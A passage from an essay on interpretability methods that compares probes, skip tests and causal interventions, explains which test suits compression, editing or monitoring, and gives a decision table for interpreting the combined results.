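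The third criterion also distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, a probe could usually predict who would leave, even though the model usually answered the "promised" questions incorrectly. If later layers can read what the probe reads, the activations were mostly right but the model failed to use them, so correcting them at that layer would do little good.

Harding's test for use has the same difficulty with compensation as other ablations. Component A in the first network, for example, would fail the test unless the researcher held B at its original value.

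*Representation in large language models* (2025) raises two philosophical objections: a general account should not make representation depend on a particular task, and it should not require misrepresentation. For instance, a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to reliable success in a particular domain. The first objection matters less for experiments than for a general theory, because researchers have to measure an ablation's damage on some task anyway. The second is a good reason not to equate every misrepresentation with a wrong answer.

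### Choosing a test for a purpose

Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic response to competing explanations. If people want to predict or control a network, an explanation that lets them do so may be good enough, even if it isn't the only one. The same reasoning can guide the choice of test.

Someone who wants to make a model smaller needs a skip test. The test should remove all the unwanted layers together and measure performance on the tasks the smaller model will be used for. If the model works well enough without those layers, it doesn't matter whether they contain readable information or respond to patches.

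Someone who wants to edit a model needs to test the same intervention that the edit will make. A direction that works through a dormant route can still be useful for editing. Wu and colleagues have good reason to value the ability to control behaviour, but that ability doesn't show how the model normally produces the behaviour.

A monitor checks a model's activations for signs of some property. It needs a probe that stays accurate on the inputs it will be used on. If the monitor only has to detect a fact about the input, such as the topic of a message, it can work even if the model doesn't use that fact.

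A monitor meant to predict the model's *behaviour* needs more evidence. In the first network, the idle slot R always holds the correct label. If A and B both failed, the network's answers would be no better than chance, but R would still hold that label. A probe on R would therefore be of little use for detecting the network's mistakes, even though it would read the label accurately.

Causal interventions don't make probes and skip tests unnecessary, although an intervention that tests a precise prediction is usually the strongest of the three for explaining a network's ordinary behaviour. An intervention may have no effect because a backup mechanism compensates for the change, or it may have an effect only because it activates a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Probes and skip tests help to identify these cases.

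### What to test next

The table below covers one component and one property. "Readable" means a linear probe on the component's output beats suitable controls. "Harmed by skipping" means the network does worse without the component. "Changed by intervention" means the network's answer changes when some or all of the component's output is replaced with its output on an input with a different label, while later components are free to react. "No" means a test sensitive enough to detect an effect found none.

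Components A and R from the first section belong in the fourth row, B in the last, and the vector (s, s·y) in the fifth.

| Readable? | Harmed by skipping? | Changed by intervention? | Live explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The network uses the property here, or the patch changed something else too | Patch from inputs with the same label, then patch the whole output |
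| Yes | Yes | No | The component does another necessary job, or later components correct a wrong value but can't replace a missing one | Repeat the patch with later components held at their original values |
| Yes | No | Yes | The network also gets the property from elsewhere, or the patch opened a dormant route | Patch the whole output, then skip the component together with likely duplicates |
| Yes | No | No | The component holds an idle copy, or later components compensate for changes to it | Repeat the patch with later components held at their original values |
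| No | Yes | Yes | The property has a form that the probe can't read, or the patch changed a different property | Compare patches from inputs with the same and different labels, then try a nonlinear probe |
| No | Yes | No | The component handles another property, or later layers rely on a constant that it writes | Replace its output with the average instead of removing it |
| No | No | Yes | The probe missed a property that the network can also get elsewhere, or the patch did general damage | Compare patches from inputs with the same and different labels |
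| No | No | No | The component has no role in handling the property, or it is a dormant backup | Remove the main component, then probe and skip this one again |
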